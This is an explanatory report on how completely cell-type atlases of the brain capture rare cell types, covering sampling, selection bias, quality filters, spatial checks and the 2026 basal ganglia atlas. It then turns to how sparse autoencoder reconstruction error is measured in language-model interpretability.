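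The clustering algorithm can also limit the number of clusters. Bhaduri and colleagues found that the number levelled off along with preservation, but that clustering each group again by itself produced many more. The first plateau therefore partly reflected the finest division the algorithm would make in one pass. Their method also linked each cell to its ten nearest neighbours in gene activity, which makes rare types harder to separate. If a sample contains only six cells of a type, each has at most five neighbours of its own type, so at least half of its links go to other types.

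Rules about minimum size have a similar effect. In every round of clustering, Langlieb and colleagues discarded any cluster with fewer cells than the square root of the number being clustered. The first round included 5.9 million nuclei, so the limit was about 2,400, and a smaller type distinctive enough to split off in that round could have been lost. The rule removed 100,280 nuclei, or 1.6% of the total, though many of these may have been debris. *Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification*, which presents a newer method for finding rare cells, explains that standard algorithms favour large populations and often merge or discard small clusters.

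Downsampling is also circular, because it measures how well a subset of cells reproduces the clusters found in the larger set. If the larger set never separated a cell type, that type cannot count as lost. Bhaduri and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot show whether either clustering is accurate.

This helps explain why one team can consider 50,000 cells "enough" while another finds thousands of clusters with 4.4 million. The table shows how many cells of a type each sample would contain on average.

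| Frequency of the type | 50,000 cells | 611,034 cells (cerebellum atlas) | 4,388,420 cells (whole-brain nucleus atlas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 6,110 | 43,884 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 611 | 4,388 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 61 | 439 |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 6 | 44 |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4 |

A sample of 50,000 cells should give a good view of types that make up 1% of cells and a rough view of those that make up 0.1%. It would contain, on average, less than one cell from each of the 3,061 smallest clusters in the nucleus atlas. The two results are consistent because Bhaduri and colleagues studied broad types, and their measure gave little weight to types this rare.

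### Sampling broadly, then enriching

Sequencing more cells is an expensive way to find rare types. A researcher would have to sequence 9 million cells to expect 90 of a type that makes up 0.001% of the population, and nearly all the rest would belong to familiar types. Bhaduri and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a broad survey of a modest number of cells, spread over more individuals or stages of development, and then running separate experiments that enrich the rare populations or deplete the very common ones.

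*The Human Cell Atlas White Paper* proposes a similar strategy, called a "Sky Dive" because it starts with a wide view and adds detail on the way down. After a uniform survey, researchers sort the cells into "buckets" by their markers and repeat the power calculation within each bucket. One bucket is for cells with none of the markers, where an undescribed type might well end up. As a check that doesn't rely on clustering, researchers also sequence the RNA of the whole tissue in bulk and look for gene activity that the listed types cannot account for. This check can reveal a missing type only if the type is fairly common and distinctive.

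Sorting used to depend on antibodies that stick to proteins on the cell surface, but many cell types have no suitable antibody, and the method doesn't work when researchers have only nuclei. Newer methods sort by RNA. *Transcript-guided targeted cell enrichment for scalable single-nucleus RNA sequencing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which researchers choose five to ten genes active mainly in the target type, attach fluorescent probes to their RNA, and use a machine to separate the glowing nuclei. In a test on oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, sorting raised their share of mouse brain nuclei from about 5.7% to 93%, a 16-fold enrichment. For a rare type, such as the hormone-producing cells of the pineal gland, which are less than 0.01% of brain cells, a similar gain would reduce the sequencing needed from millions of cells to hundreds of thousands.

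Liao and colleagues have to choose the genes from existing data, so enrichment can't target a type that has never appeared in any data set. It can still reveal new subtypes of a known type if they share its markers.

Depletion doesn't have this limitation. If one familiar type makes up 90% of a tissue, removing it makes every other type ten times as common, including those that nobody has described. *Transcript-specific enrichment enables profiling rare cell states via scRNA-seq* presents a method that can select cells by the presence or absence of particular RNA, so it could be used for enrichment or depletion. Removing familiar cells seems the better use for finding missing types in a census.

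### Newer design tools

Much recent work still plans new experiments using the cell types that earlier ones found. *Renal Single-Cell RNA Sequencing and Digital Cytometry in Dogs*, a study of an inherited kidney disease, used SCOPIT with data from one affected dog to calculate that at least 9,615 cells were needed for an 80% chance of sampling 92 cells from every population. *Integrated single-cell atlas of human atherosclerotic plaques* uses a finished atlas to choose the number of patients, the number of cells and the sequencing depth together, within a fixed budget. This improves planning, but the method is designed to detect differences in gene activity between known types and doesn't estimate how many types are missing.

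*Nonparametric Bayesian multi-armed bandits for single cell experiment design* (2019) presents a method that does address missing types. After each batch of cells, a statistical model estimates the chance that each available source, such as a stage of development, will yield a new type, and researchers take the next batch from a source where that chance looks high. Like the estimators that ecologists use, the model allows for types not yet seen, so nobody has to assume a frequency for them. In tests on data from the Mouse Cell Atlas, the method needed substantially fewer cells than related methods to find a similar variety of types.

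Those tests used cells whose types were already known. In a live experiment, researchers would have to identify the types in each batch before choosing the next source, and a single cell of a new type would not stand out as new. *scDesign2* uses simulation to examine how the number of cells affects the detection of rare types. It generates data sets with thirteen different numbers of cells, runs two rare-cell detection programs on each, and counts how many rare cells the programs find and how many other cells they flag by mistake. The total amount of sequencing stays fixed, so a larger sample has more rare cells but less RNA data on each cell. Researchers can use the results to choose a number of cells at which detection works, but only for a rare type already known well enough to simulate.

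## What a census misses however many cells it samples

A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance variation in which cells a researcher draws. It does not correct selection bias, which occurs when cells of some types are less likely than others to reach the data set. Saturation calculations assume that researchers sample at random from the tissue, but they sample only from the cells that survive dissection, separation and filtering.

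Let $p_i$ be the share of type $i$ in the tissue and $s_i$ the chance that one of its cells gets through every stage. As the sample grows, the type's share of the data approaches

$$q_i = \frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

and not $p_i$. Losses at successive stages multiply. Suppose that half of all cells survive separation and 60% of the survivors pass the filters, so 30% get through. A fragile type makes up 0.1% of the tissue, but only 5% of its cells survive separation and only 20% of those pass, so 1% get through. Its share of the data is then about 0.0033%. A data set of 4 million cells would contain about 130 of them instead of 4,000. If $s_i$ is zero, the data will contain none, whatever the sample size.

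Good's coverage formula has the same limitation because it estimates coverage of the cells that survive. It could give an estimate of 99.9% for a tissue where a tenth of the cells belong to a type that never survives.

### Choosing the animals and cutting the tissue

A census can miss cell types because of the animals it samples. The 317 mice that Yao and colleagues used were young adults, 50 to 71 days old, with the same inbred genetic background. Their atlas cannot contain a cell type that exists only in infancy, old age or disease. Five small clusters were specific to one sex, four to males and one to females, so a census of males alone would have missed a cluster. About 1.1 million of the cells came from mice in the dark phase of their daily cycle, but no cluster consisted only of those cells.

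In the next stage, dissection, Yao and colleagues covered every major region. They sometimes dissected neighbouring regions together because small regions are hard to cut out separately and yield few cells. The sample then includes cells from the small region, but cells from its larger neighbours may greatly outnumber them.

Thin slices can miss a small region altogether. To locate their clusters, Yao and colleagues also imaged 59 slices of one mouse brain, taken 200 micrometres apart. When they aligned the slices with a standard map of the brain, they found no cells from seven of its 554 smallest grey-matter regions, and imaging more cells in the same slices would not have captured those regions.

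### Fragile neurons, whole cells and nuclei

To sequence whole cells, researchers have to pull them out of a dense tangle of fibres, and large neurons often break. Yao and colleagues say they probably lost a disproportionate number of Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, and of large motor neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. Damaged cells that survive are also harder to classify, because they leak RNA. The atlas's Purkinje cells initially formed two clusters, one with many detected genes and one with few. The team discarded the cluster with few genes as low quality, although Purkinje cells were already scarce in the data.

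Sequencing nuclei avoids some of this damage. Yao and colleagues collected nuclei from the midbrain and hindbrain and found several clusters that had hardly any counterparts among their whole cells. They added these and some closely related clusters to the atlas, 31 in all, with a total of 1,687 nuclei. About 7 million whole-cell profiles had failed to represent these populations properly.

A census of nuclei can miss types that a census of whole cells includes, and similar types are harder to distinguish because nuclei contain less RNA. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared cell types from three primates with those in the mouse atlases. Two types from the internal globus pallidus, a small structure deep in the brain, were missing from the mouse single-nucleus data but present in the whole-cell data. The cause could equally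 be the use of nuclei or too few samples from the right place. Combining the two methods gave a fuller list than using nuclei alone.

### What quality filters discard

Yao and colleagues' first filter removed 38% of their profiles, and later rounds brought the total loss to 42%. The 42% is a share of profiles, not of cell types. If the filters had removed the same share of every type, they would have made the sample smaller without biasing it.

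The filters could not treat all types equally, because they use properties that differ between types. One is the number of genes detected in a cell, which had to be at least 2,000 for most neurons. Another is a quality score based on 62 genes that are highly active in nearly all healthy cells. The team also removed cells with very low scores, because they resembled bare nuclei.

Yao and colleagues adjusted these thresholds to each cell's broad class, which they determined by comparing the cell with a preliminary list of types. For instance, they did not apply the 2,000-gene minimum to granule cells, which are very small neurons. They could make that exception because granule cells are well known. The general threshold might well have excluded an undescribed neuron with equally little RNA.

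The team also looked for whole clusters of bad profiles. They called a cluster a likely group of doublets if almost everything that distinguished it from one cluster was typical of a second, and almost everything that distinguished it from the second was typical of the first. To avoid flagging real transitional types, they applied this rule only when those two clusters were not closely related, and they inspected borderline cases by hand. A real type could still look like a group of doublets if it combined the gene activity of two distant types and had few distinctive genes of its own.

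Yao and colleagues identified 1,134 such "noise" clusters, counting both doublets and low-quality cells, or about a fifth as many clusters as the final atlas contains. Together they held 191,671 cells. Most were probably noise, and keeping them would have added false types to the list. But a stricter filter that removes more false types is also more likely to remove real ones, and sequencing more cells doesn't eliminate that trade-off.

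### Checking the list against intact tissue

Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity in slices of tissue without separating the cells. Fragile neurons stay in place, so researchers can use the method to check for cells lost during separation.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, used a version called MERFISH on 245 slices, each 10 micrometres thick, from four mice. They chose more than 1,100 genes and gave each a barcode of 32 binary digits, four of which were ones. Probes carrying each gene's barcode bound to its RNA. In each of 16 rounds of imaging, fluorescent molecules in two colours revealed two of the digits, so the rounds and colours in which a spot lit up identified its gene. Software then outlined the cells and assigned each RNA molecule to the cell containing it.

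The team imaged about 10 million cells, of which 9.3 million passed quality control. This is a loss of about 7%, compared with 42% in the sequencing data. After they cut away the edges of some slices and left out torn ones, 8.4 million remained. (The filters still included an upper limit on cell size, which may have removed some large neurons here too.)

Zhang and colleagues then matched the imaged cells to the clusters of Yao and colleagues. For each imaged cell, they found 100 sequenced cells with similar gene activity and gave it the label that most of them shared. The confidence score was essentially the share of those 100 cells that had that label. They required a score of at least 0.8 for a subclass (one of the atlas's 338 broader groups) and at least 0.5 for a cluster. Of the imaged cells, 83% passed the subclass threshold and 74% passed the cluster threshold. About 5.8 million of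 the 8.4 million passed both.

The remaining cells do not necessarily belong to missing types. Many cells extend beyond a slice 10 micrometres thick, so part of their RNA is missing, and software can assign a neighbour's RNA to the wrong cell. A limited set of genes may also fail to separate similar clusters. Yao and colleagues tested this for their own smaller imaging panel of 500 genes by using only those genes to classify sequenced cells whose clusters they already knew. They identified the right subclass for 97.2% of the cells but the right cluster for only 76.6%. Gradual changes in gene activity also leave some cells between two clusters, with low confidence scores for both.

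A cell halfway between two clusters of the same subclass still has a clear subclass, so similar clusters and gradual changes explain uncertainty about clusters better than uncertainty about subclasses. The 17% of cells without a confident subclass are therefore a better place to look for missing types, although many of them were probably just measured poorly.

Location can help tell these explanations apart. Poor measurements should be scattered fairly widely. Many brain cell types occupy a small area, so a missing type should leave a patch of poorly matched cells. Yao and colleagues found such patches, which they call "holes", in their spatial map. They then recovered cell types from nuclei that had been missing from the list of clusters, and these types explained the holes.

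A confident match is weaker evidence of completeness than it appears, because the matching method can only assign labels already on the list. If a cell belongs to an undescribed type that resembles one known cluster much more than any other, all 100 of its nearest sequenced cells may come from that cluster, and its confidence score will be high. The share of unmatched cells is thus neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share that belong to missing types.

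The choice of genes makes unknown types harder to see. Zhang and colleagues selected most of their panel from genes that differed between the sequenced clusters, adding genes until every pair of clusters was distinguished by at least three in each direction. This locates known clusters efficiently, but the panel would include a gene used only by an unknown type only by chance. Such a type could still show up through an unusual combination of panel genes or as a hole in the map. But if its distinctive genes are all outside the panel, its cells will look like those of a known type.

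The sequencing and imaging results are also not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues observed 5,275 of the 5,322 sequenced clusters (more than 99%), but Yao and colleagues had already used absence from spatial data as one reason to discard a cluster as noise, which partly explains the high agreement. The agreement is evidence that few of the listed clusters are artefacts of pulling cells apart, but it is much weaker evidence about types that sequencing never found.

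### The basal ganglia atlas of November 2026

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, learning and motivation. On 12 November 2026, an international project to map the cells of mammalian brains published an atlas of the basal ganglia in 28 papers, according to The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026). The central list, by Johansen and colleagues, has 61 groups of cells shared by humans, macaques and marmosets, and is based on 1.8 million nuclei. Together, the 28 papers cover 25.5 million cells.

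Atlas builders have no complete list of cell types to check their atlas against. Peter Strick, a neurobiologist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the atlas is like the parts list in a kit, which one uses to check that everything is there. That comparison fits the atlas's use as a reference better than its completeness. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, which led much of the work, told National Geographic (*Scientists Discover a Neuron That May Play a Role in Schizophrenia*, 2026) that researchers have no common understanding of how many cell types the human brain contains or whether their knowledge is comprehensive.

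The new atlas also has selection effects. Johansen and colleagues sorted the nuclei so that about 70% came from neurons, which improves the chance of finding rare neurons but means fewer other cells are sampled. Two of the 61 groups had no counterpart in earlier atlases and may come from tissue just outside the basal ganglia, so imprecise dissection can add types to a list as well as remove them. The team also reviewed clusters that aligned poorly across the three species and excluded those that failed its criteria. This protects against errors in one species' data but puts a type found only in humans at greater risk of exclusion, although the team also provides separate lists for each species.

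The human nuclei came from only six donors. *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the atlas, describes a companion study of nearly 4 million cells from 178 adult donors. In the two brain areas that study examined, the mix of cells varied from person to person, especially among non-neuronal cells, and some types became less common with age. Sequencing more nuclei from the same six people would not capture this variation.

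How researchers divide the tissue can matter more than how many pieces they take. Johansen and colleagues sampled human structures more densely than macaque or marmoset ones, but the macaques and marmosets supplied a disproportionate share of the rare types. One likely reason is that marmoset basal ganglia are small enough to cut into tiles and sample in full. The team still thinks it probably under-sampled rare types confined to small areas.

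*A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes how researchers in the wider project validated the list by checking marker genes, comparing the types with those in earlier atlases and testing whether they could recover the types across species. These are good tests of whether the listed types are real and repeatable, but they might not reveal a type that every data set had lost.

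### A rare neuron that earlier atlases had already sampled

The atlas's best-known discovery is a rare type of neuron in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Most neurons there are medium spiny neurons, which researchers classify by their dopamine receptor (D1 or D2) and by whether they belong to small patches called striosomes or to the surrounding matrix.

Johansen and colleagues found a group of D2 neurons that did not fit this scheme. The neurons expressed marker genes of both striosome and matrix neurons. They also had some gene activity typical of a third, "eccentric" kind of medium spiny neuron, but lacked that kind's usual marker. The team first named the group the "StrioMat Hybrid". National Geographic calls the rare neuron STR D2 SMYD2-HTR7. This is almost certainly the same population, because SMYD2 is the marker the team identified for the hybrid and HTR7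 marks some of its clusters. The name may have changed because the Allen Institute updated its *Cross-Species Basal Ganglia Taxonomy* in November 2026.

A profile that mixes the markers of two types could come from a doublet, so evidence from other methods was important. Imaging showed that the neurons occupy characteristic positions in the striatum. The team also used Patch-seq, in which researchers record a single neuron's electrical activity and then sequence its RNA. The hybrid neurons differed from others in shape and electrical behaviour, which would be hard to explain if the group consisted of doublets. A companion study found that chemical marks on the SMYD2 gene also distinguished the group.

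The hybrid neurons make up about 3.4% of classical D2 neurons and 1% of all medium spiny neurons. Johansen and colleagues suggest that this rarity helps explain why earlier single-cell studies had not described them. Rarity can be only part of the explanation, because large atlases routinely find far rarer types. Medium spiny neurons are about 75% of the neurons in the primate basal ganglia, so a random sample of 10,000 basal ganglia neurons would contain about 75 hybrids.

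Earlier atlases had already sampled these cells. When Johansen and colleagues compared their groups with older data, the hybrid matched a cluster in a human whole-brain atlas, listed only as MSN_221, and two supertypes in the mouse atlas by Yao and colleagues. The earlier teams had partly separated these cells from others, but nobody had recognised them as a distinct type shared across species. The main thing missing was the evidence needed to interpret the clusters, which came from comparing species and combining several kinds of measurement.

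In other cases, earlier atlases had merged types. Johansen and colleagues distinguish three groups of neurons that use the signalling chemical acetylcholine, which the earlier mouse and human atlases had combined. A type can therefore be missing from an atlas's list even though its cells passed every filter and appear in the published data.

Such merging could hide a possible link to schizophrenia. Johansen and colleagues used large genetic studies of psychiatric disorders to test whether the genes associated with each disorder were unusually active in particular groups of cells. Genes associated with schizophrenia were unusually active in the hybrid neurons. If an atlas had merged the hybrids with the classical D2 neurons, the hybrids would have contributed only about 3% of the average profile, and any signal specific to them could have disappeared.

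The test identifies cells in which risk genes are active, but it doesn't show that those cells cause the disease. Other medium spiny neurons also had significant associations, and most of these were in the lower (ventral) striatum. The genetic studies drew mainly on people of European ancestry. Laramie Duncan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who was not involved, told National Geographic that the findings are probably true, since similar methods had already identified other cells potentially associated with schizophrenia. Nelson Johansen said that researchers still need to find out whether the neurons behave differently in people with schizophrenia, and whether manipulating them affects the disease.

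## What explained variance measures and what it ignores

An atlas has no record of a cell that dies during dissection, but researchers can measure what an SAE fails to reconstruct. They usually use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is simple to compute but which readers can easily overinterpret.

### Computing FVU

If $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

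The denominator is the error from guessing the mean every time. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the mean.

Suppose four tokens have activations of two numbers each, with a mean of (4, 1). The SAE has no bias and one latent, which points along the first coordinate.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
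|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| (6, 2) | (6, 0) | 4 | 5 |

The mean squared error is 2 and the variance is 5, so FVU is 40%. The second number contributes only a fifth of the variance, but the SAE always outputs 0 for it, even though its average is 1. A bias of (0, 1) would lower FVU to 20%.

Some papers use other formulas. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations, which ignores any error that is the same on every token. That gives 20% for the table, even without the bias. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, and the average of these ratios here is 15%. The same reconstruction can therefore score 40%, 20% or 15%, so published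 figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

Comparisons of explained variance also need to use similar text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs specialised in one domain explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs.

FVU means little without L0, the average number of active latents. Principal component analysis can describe each activation exactly if it uses as many directions as the activation has dimensions. FVU is then zero, but nearly every direction is active on every token, so the description is no simpler than the original. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that, at the other extreme, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. It could do this by giving every possible activation its own latent, which would teach researchers nothing about the model.

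In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### What the error does to the model's predictions

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike. Here it would be 40% regardless of which number in the table the model's later layers used. The SAE's error would be harmless if they used only the first number, but if they used only the second, the SAE would have deleted everything they used.

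Researchers measure the effect on the model by running it on ordinary text, replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and running the later layers on those reconstructions. They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. McDougall and colleagues report the increase in this loss alongside FVU for Gemma Scope 2.

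Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, SAEBench, converts the increase into a score called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the average loss unchanged.

Scores are often close to 1 because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.3. The SAE recovers 97% of the loss, yet the increase of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct token typically drops by about a quarter. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Gao and colleagues found reconstruction errors could degrade a model about as much as training it with only 10% of the computing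 power.

High scores are also easier to get with a high L0. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens, and another recovered 99.7% after 500 million. Their L0 values were about 1,700 and 1,900, and the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so neither SAE was usefully sparse.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so harmful and helpful changes can cancel out. Some researchers therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

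FVU and these measures can disagree in either direction. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the residual stream, a running total to which attention and MLPs add their outputs. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same at all three, but the increase in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream, probably because an error there affects everything the model has computed so far rather than just one MLP's contribution.

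End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions and not only its activations, show the opposite pattern. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that these SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence. This combination isn't clearly better, because the later layers might be reaching the same prediction through a different computation, and a researcher who wants to know how the model works would then be studying the wrong one.

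### Error nodes

To explain a particular answer, a researcher needs to know how much of it the dictionary accounts for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to measure this. Instead of SAEs, they used cross-layer transcoders, related networks whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

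Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an average normalised error of about 11.5%. When they replaced all the model's MLPs with it, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. Even so, the 11.5% error did far more damage than its size suggests, partly because errors in early layers distort the inputs to later ones.

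To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the missing part of each MLP output so that the final output exactly matches the original model's. They draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the input tokens and active latents influence one another and the output. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace an influence back past them.

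Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter:

- **Completeness** is the share of the influence on each node that comes from latents or input tokens and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight in the average.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the input tokens.

Replacement is the stricter score because it excludes any path that contains an error node. If the path from input to output has three steps, and a fifth of the influence at each step comes from an error node, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

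For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement scores differed much more, at 0.61 and 0.37. The separate transcoders' longer paths probably explain most of the gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones, and raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40.

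Researchers usually simplify a graph before they read it, which lowers its scores. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the version of completeness on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, counts only the latents that a user has put into groups.

A dictionary with good average explained variance can still fail almost completely on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

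The scores also leave out attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model draws on. The graphs take those selections as given. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model selected the earlier mention, and no error node accounts for this omission.

### High scores without the right features

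SAEBench tests SAEs on eight measures, including loss recovered and several tests of whether individual latents match recognisable concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and specific latents together, came fifth in loss recovered at an L0 below 100, but it did best on five of the eight measures over the usual range of L0.

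One of those measures starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers delete the 20 latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier now relies on profession. The deletion does not work well if several other latents also represent gender. Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered, but most designs did worse on this test.

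The test works only for concepts that researchers have thought to label. To check a whole dictionary, they need a case in which they know every feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made one by using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. They generated artificial activations with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

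When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. Much of the explained variance therefore came from a small number of common features, and some of the rest presumably came from latents that blended several features.

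Common features are only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, though one of them had a close match for just 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth recovered 99.9%. In these tests, a design could explain around 70% of the variance while finding almost none of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping each latent's direction close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This left up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so the directions were not entirely random. But these SAEs had much less freedom than normal ones to find the model's features, and they still explained only about 6% less variance.

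### Why rare features barely register

FVU is an average over tokens, so a feature's contribution depends on how often it is active. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and carries a share $s$ of the activation's squared length when it is. If its direction does not overlap with others and the activations have typical lengths, leaving it out raises FVU by about

$$\Delta\text{FVU} \approx p \times s$$

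A feature that is active on one token in 10 million and accounts for 10% of the squared length when active is a strong feature, but leaving it out raises FVU by only $10^{-7} \times 0.1 = 10^{-8}$. Leaving out a thousand of them raises FVU by 0.00001, which would be too small to show after rounding. An SAE would have to miss a million such features before FVU rose by one percentage point.

The test data may not contain a rare feature. McDougall and colleagues calculated FVU and the increase in loss for Gemma Scope 2 on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 10 million has an 81% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. If it never appears, the measured FVU would be the same whether or not the dictionary had a latent for it.

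Measures based on loss have the same weakness. Suppose that leaving out the feature makes the correct token about 150 times less likely whenever the feature is active. The loss on those tokens rises by 5, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0000005.

An attribution graph can reveal the problem because it covers a single prompt, so rare features are not averaged away. If a missing feature matters to the answer, its influence should appear as an error node. But researchers have to choose the right prompt first, and they may not know what to look for when a feature is this rare.

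### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

An error that removes something important could harm a model much more than random noise of the same size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested which kind of error SAEs make. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions did much more damage. SAEs seemed to be selectively losing information the model needed.

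The comparison may have favored the random points. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A completely random direction lies mostly along the low-variance directions, and the model may hardly respond to changes in those.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tried a more realistic baseline. They generated random activations with the same mean and the same pattern of variation as real ones, then moved the original activation towards one of them. Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in this. Moving from $x$ towards $y$ adds some of $y$ but also subtracts some of $x$, and removing part of the original activation has a large effect by itself. They instead changed the activation in the direction

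$$d = x_1 - x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two other activations, either real or generated to resemble real ones. If activations are sums of features, this adds some features and subtracts others without specifically removing the ones that were present.

On about 2 million tokens, the SAE errors were generally about as harmful as these changes. The match was close at layer 6, where Lee and Heimersheim ran most of their experiments, but it varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the evidence.

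*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the milder view of SAE errors with a different test. The test moves one activation towards another in small steps and records the step at which the model's behaviour changes fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. The model apparently responds to a reconstruction much as it does to a real activation.

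The better baseline removes most of the evidence that SAEs selectively lose what matters. But SAE errors still do about as much damage as a realistic disturbance of the same size, which implies that they are not harmless noise. These experiments all used one small model and reported averages, so they could not detect errors that were severe on only a few rare tokens.

### The part that widening does not remove

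Wider dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better, so one might expect FVU to approach zero as they grow. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found otherwise. According to Engels and colleagues, the best fit to their results was a power law with a constant term. For a dictionary of width $M$, it has the form

$$E(M) = c + a M^{-b}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the dictionary widens. Suppose the constant $c$ is 0.15 and the second term is 0.15 at a width of 16,000, halving each time the width grows 16-fold. FVU is then 30% at a width of 16,000, 22.5% at 256,000 and about 19% at 4 million. Because $c$ stays at 0.15, no dictionary would explain more than 85% of the variance, however wide it was.

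Such a constant is hard to detect while the second term is still large. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more computing power, over the range they tested. Their loss combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, so the two results are not directly comparable. A constant might also have become visible only with larger SAEs.

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may have a component with denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise. A few latents cannot reconstruct a component spread over many directions. If they are right, the constant reflects this dense component rather than missing features, and a wider SAE will not resolve it into features.

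Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60. They found that the nonlinear error, the part of the SAE error that a linear map from the activation cannot predict, stayed roughly the same at every width. It was smaller than the constant in their fit, so if both trends continue, even an extremely wide SAE would also have some linear error.

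*The Geometric Wall* connects how SAE error scales at each layer to the shape of the set of activations there. Curvature could be one reason shape matters. An SAE builds each activation by adding a few straight directions, so it may need very many latents to follow a curved surface closely. Its error would then keep falling, but perhaps so slowly that it looked constant over the widths researchers have tried.

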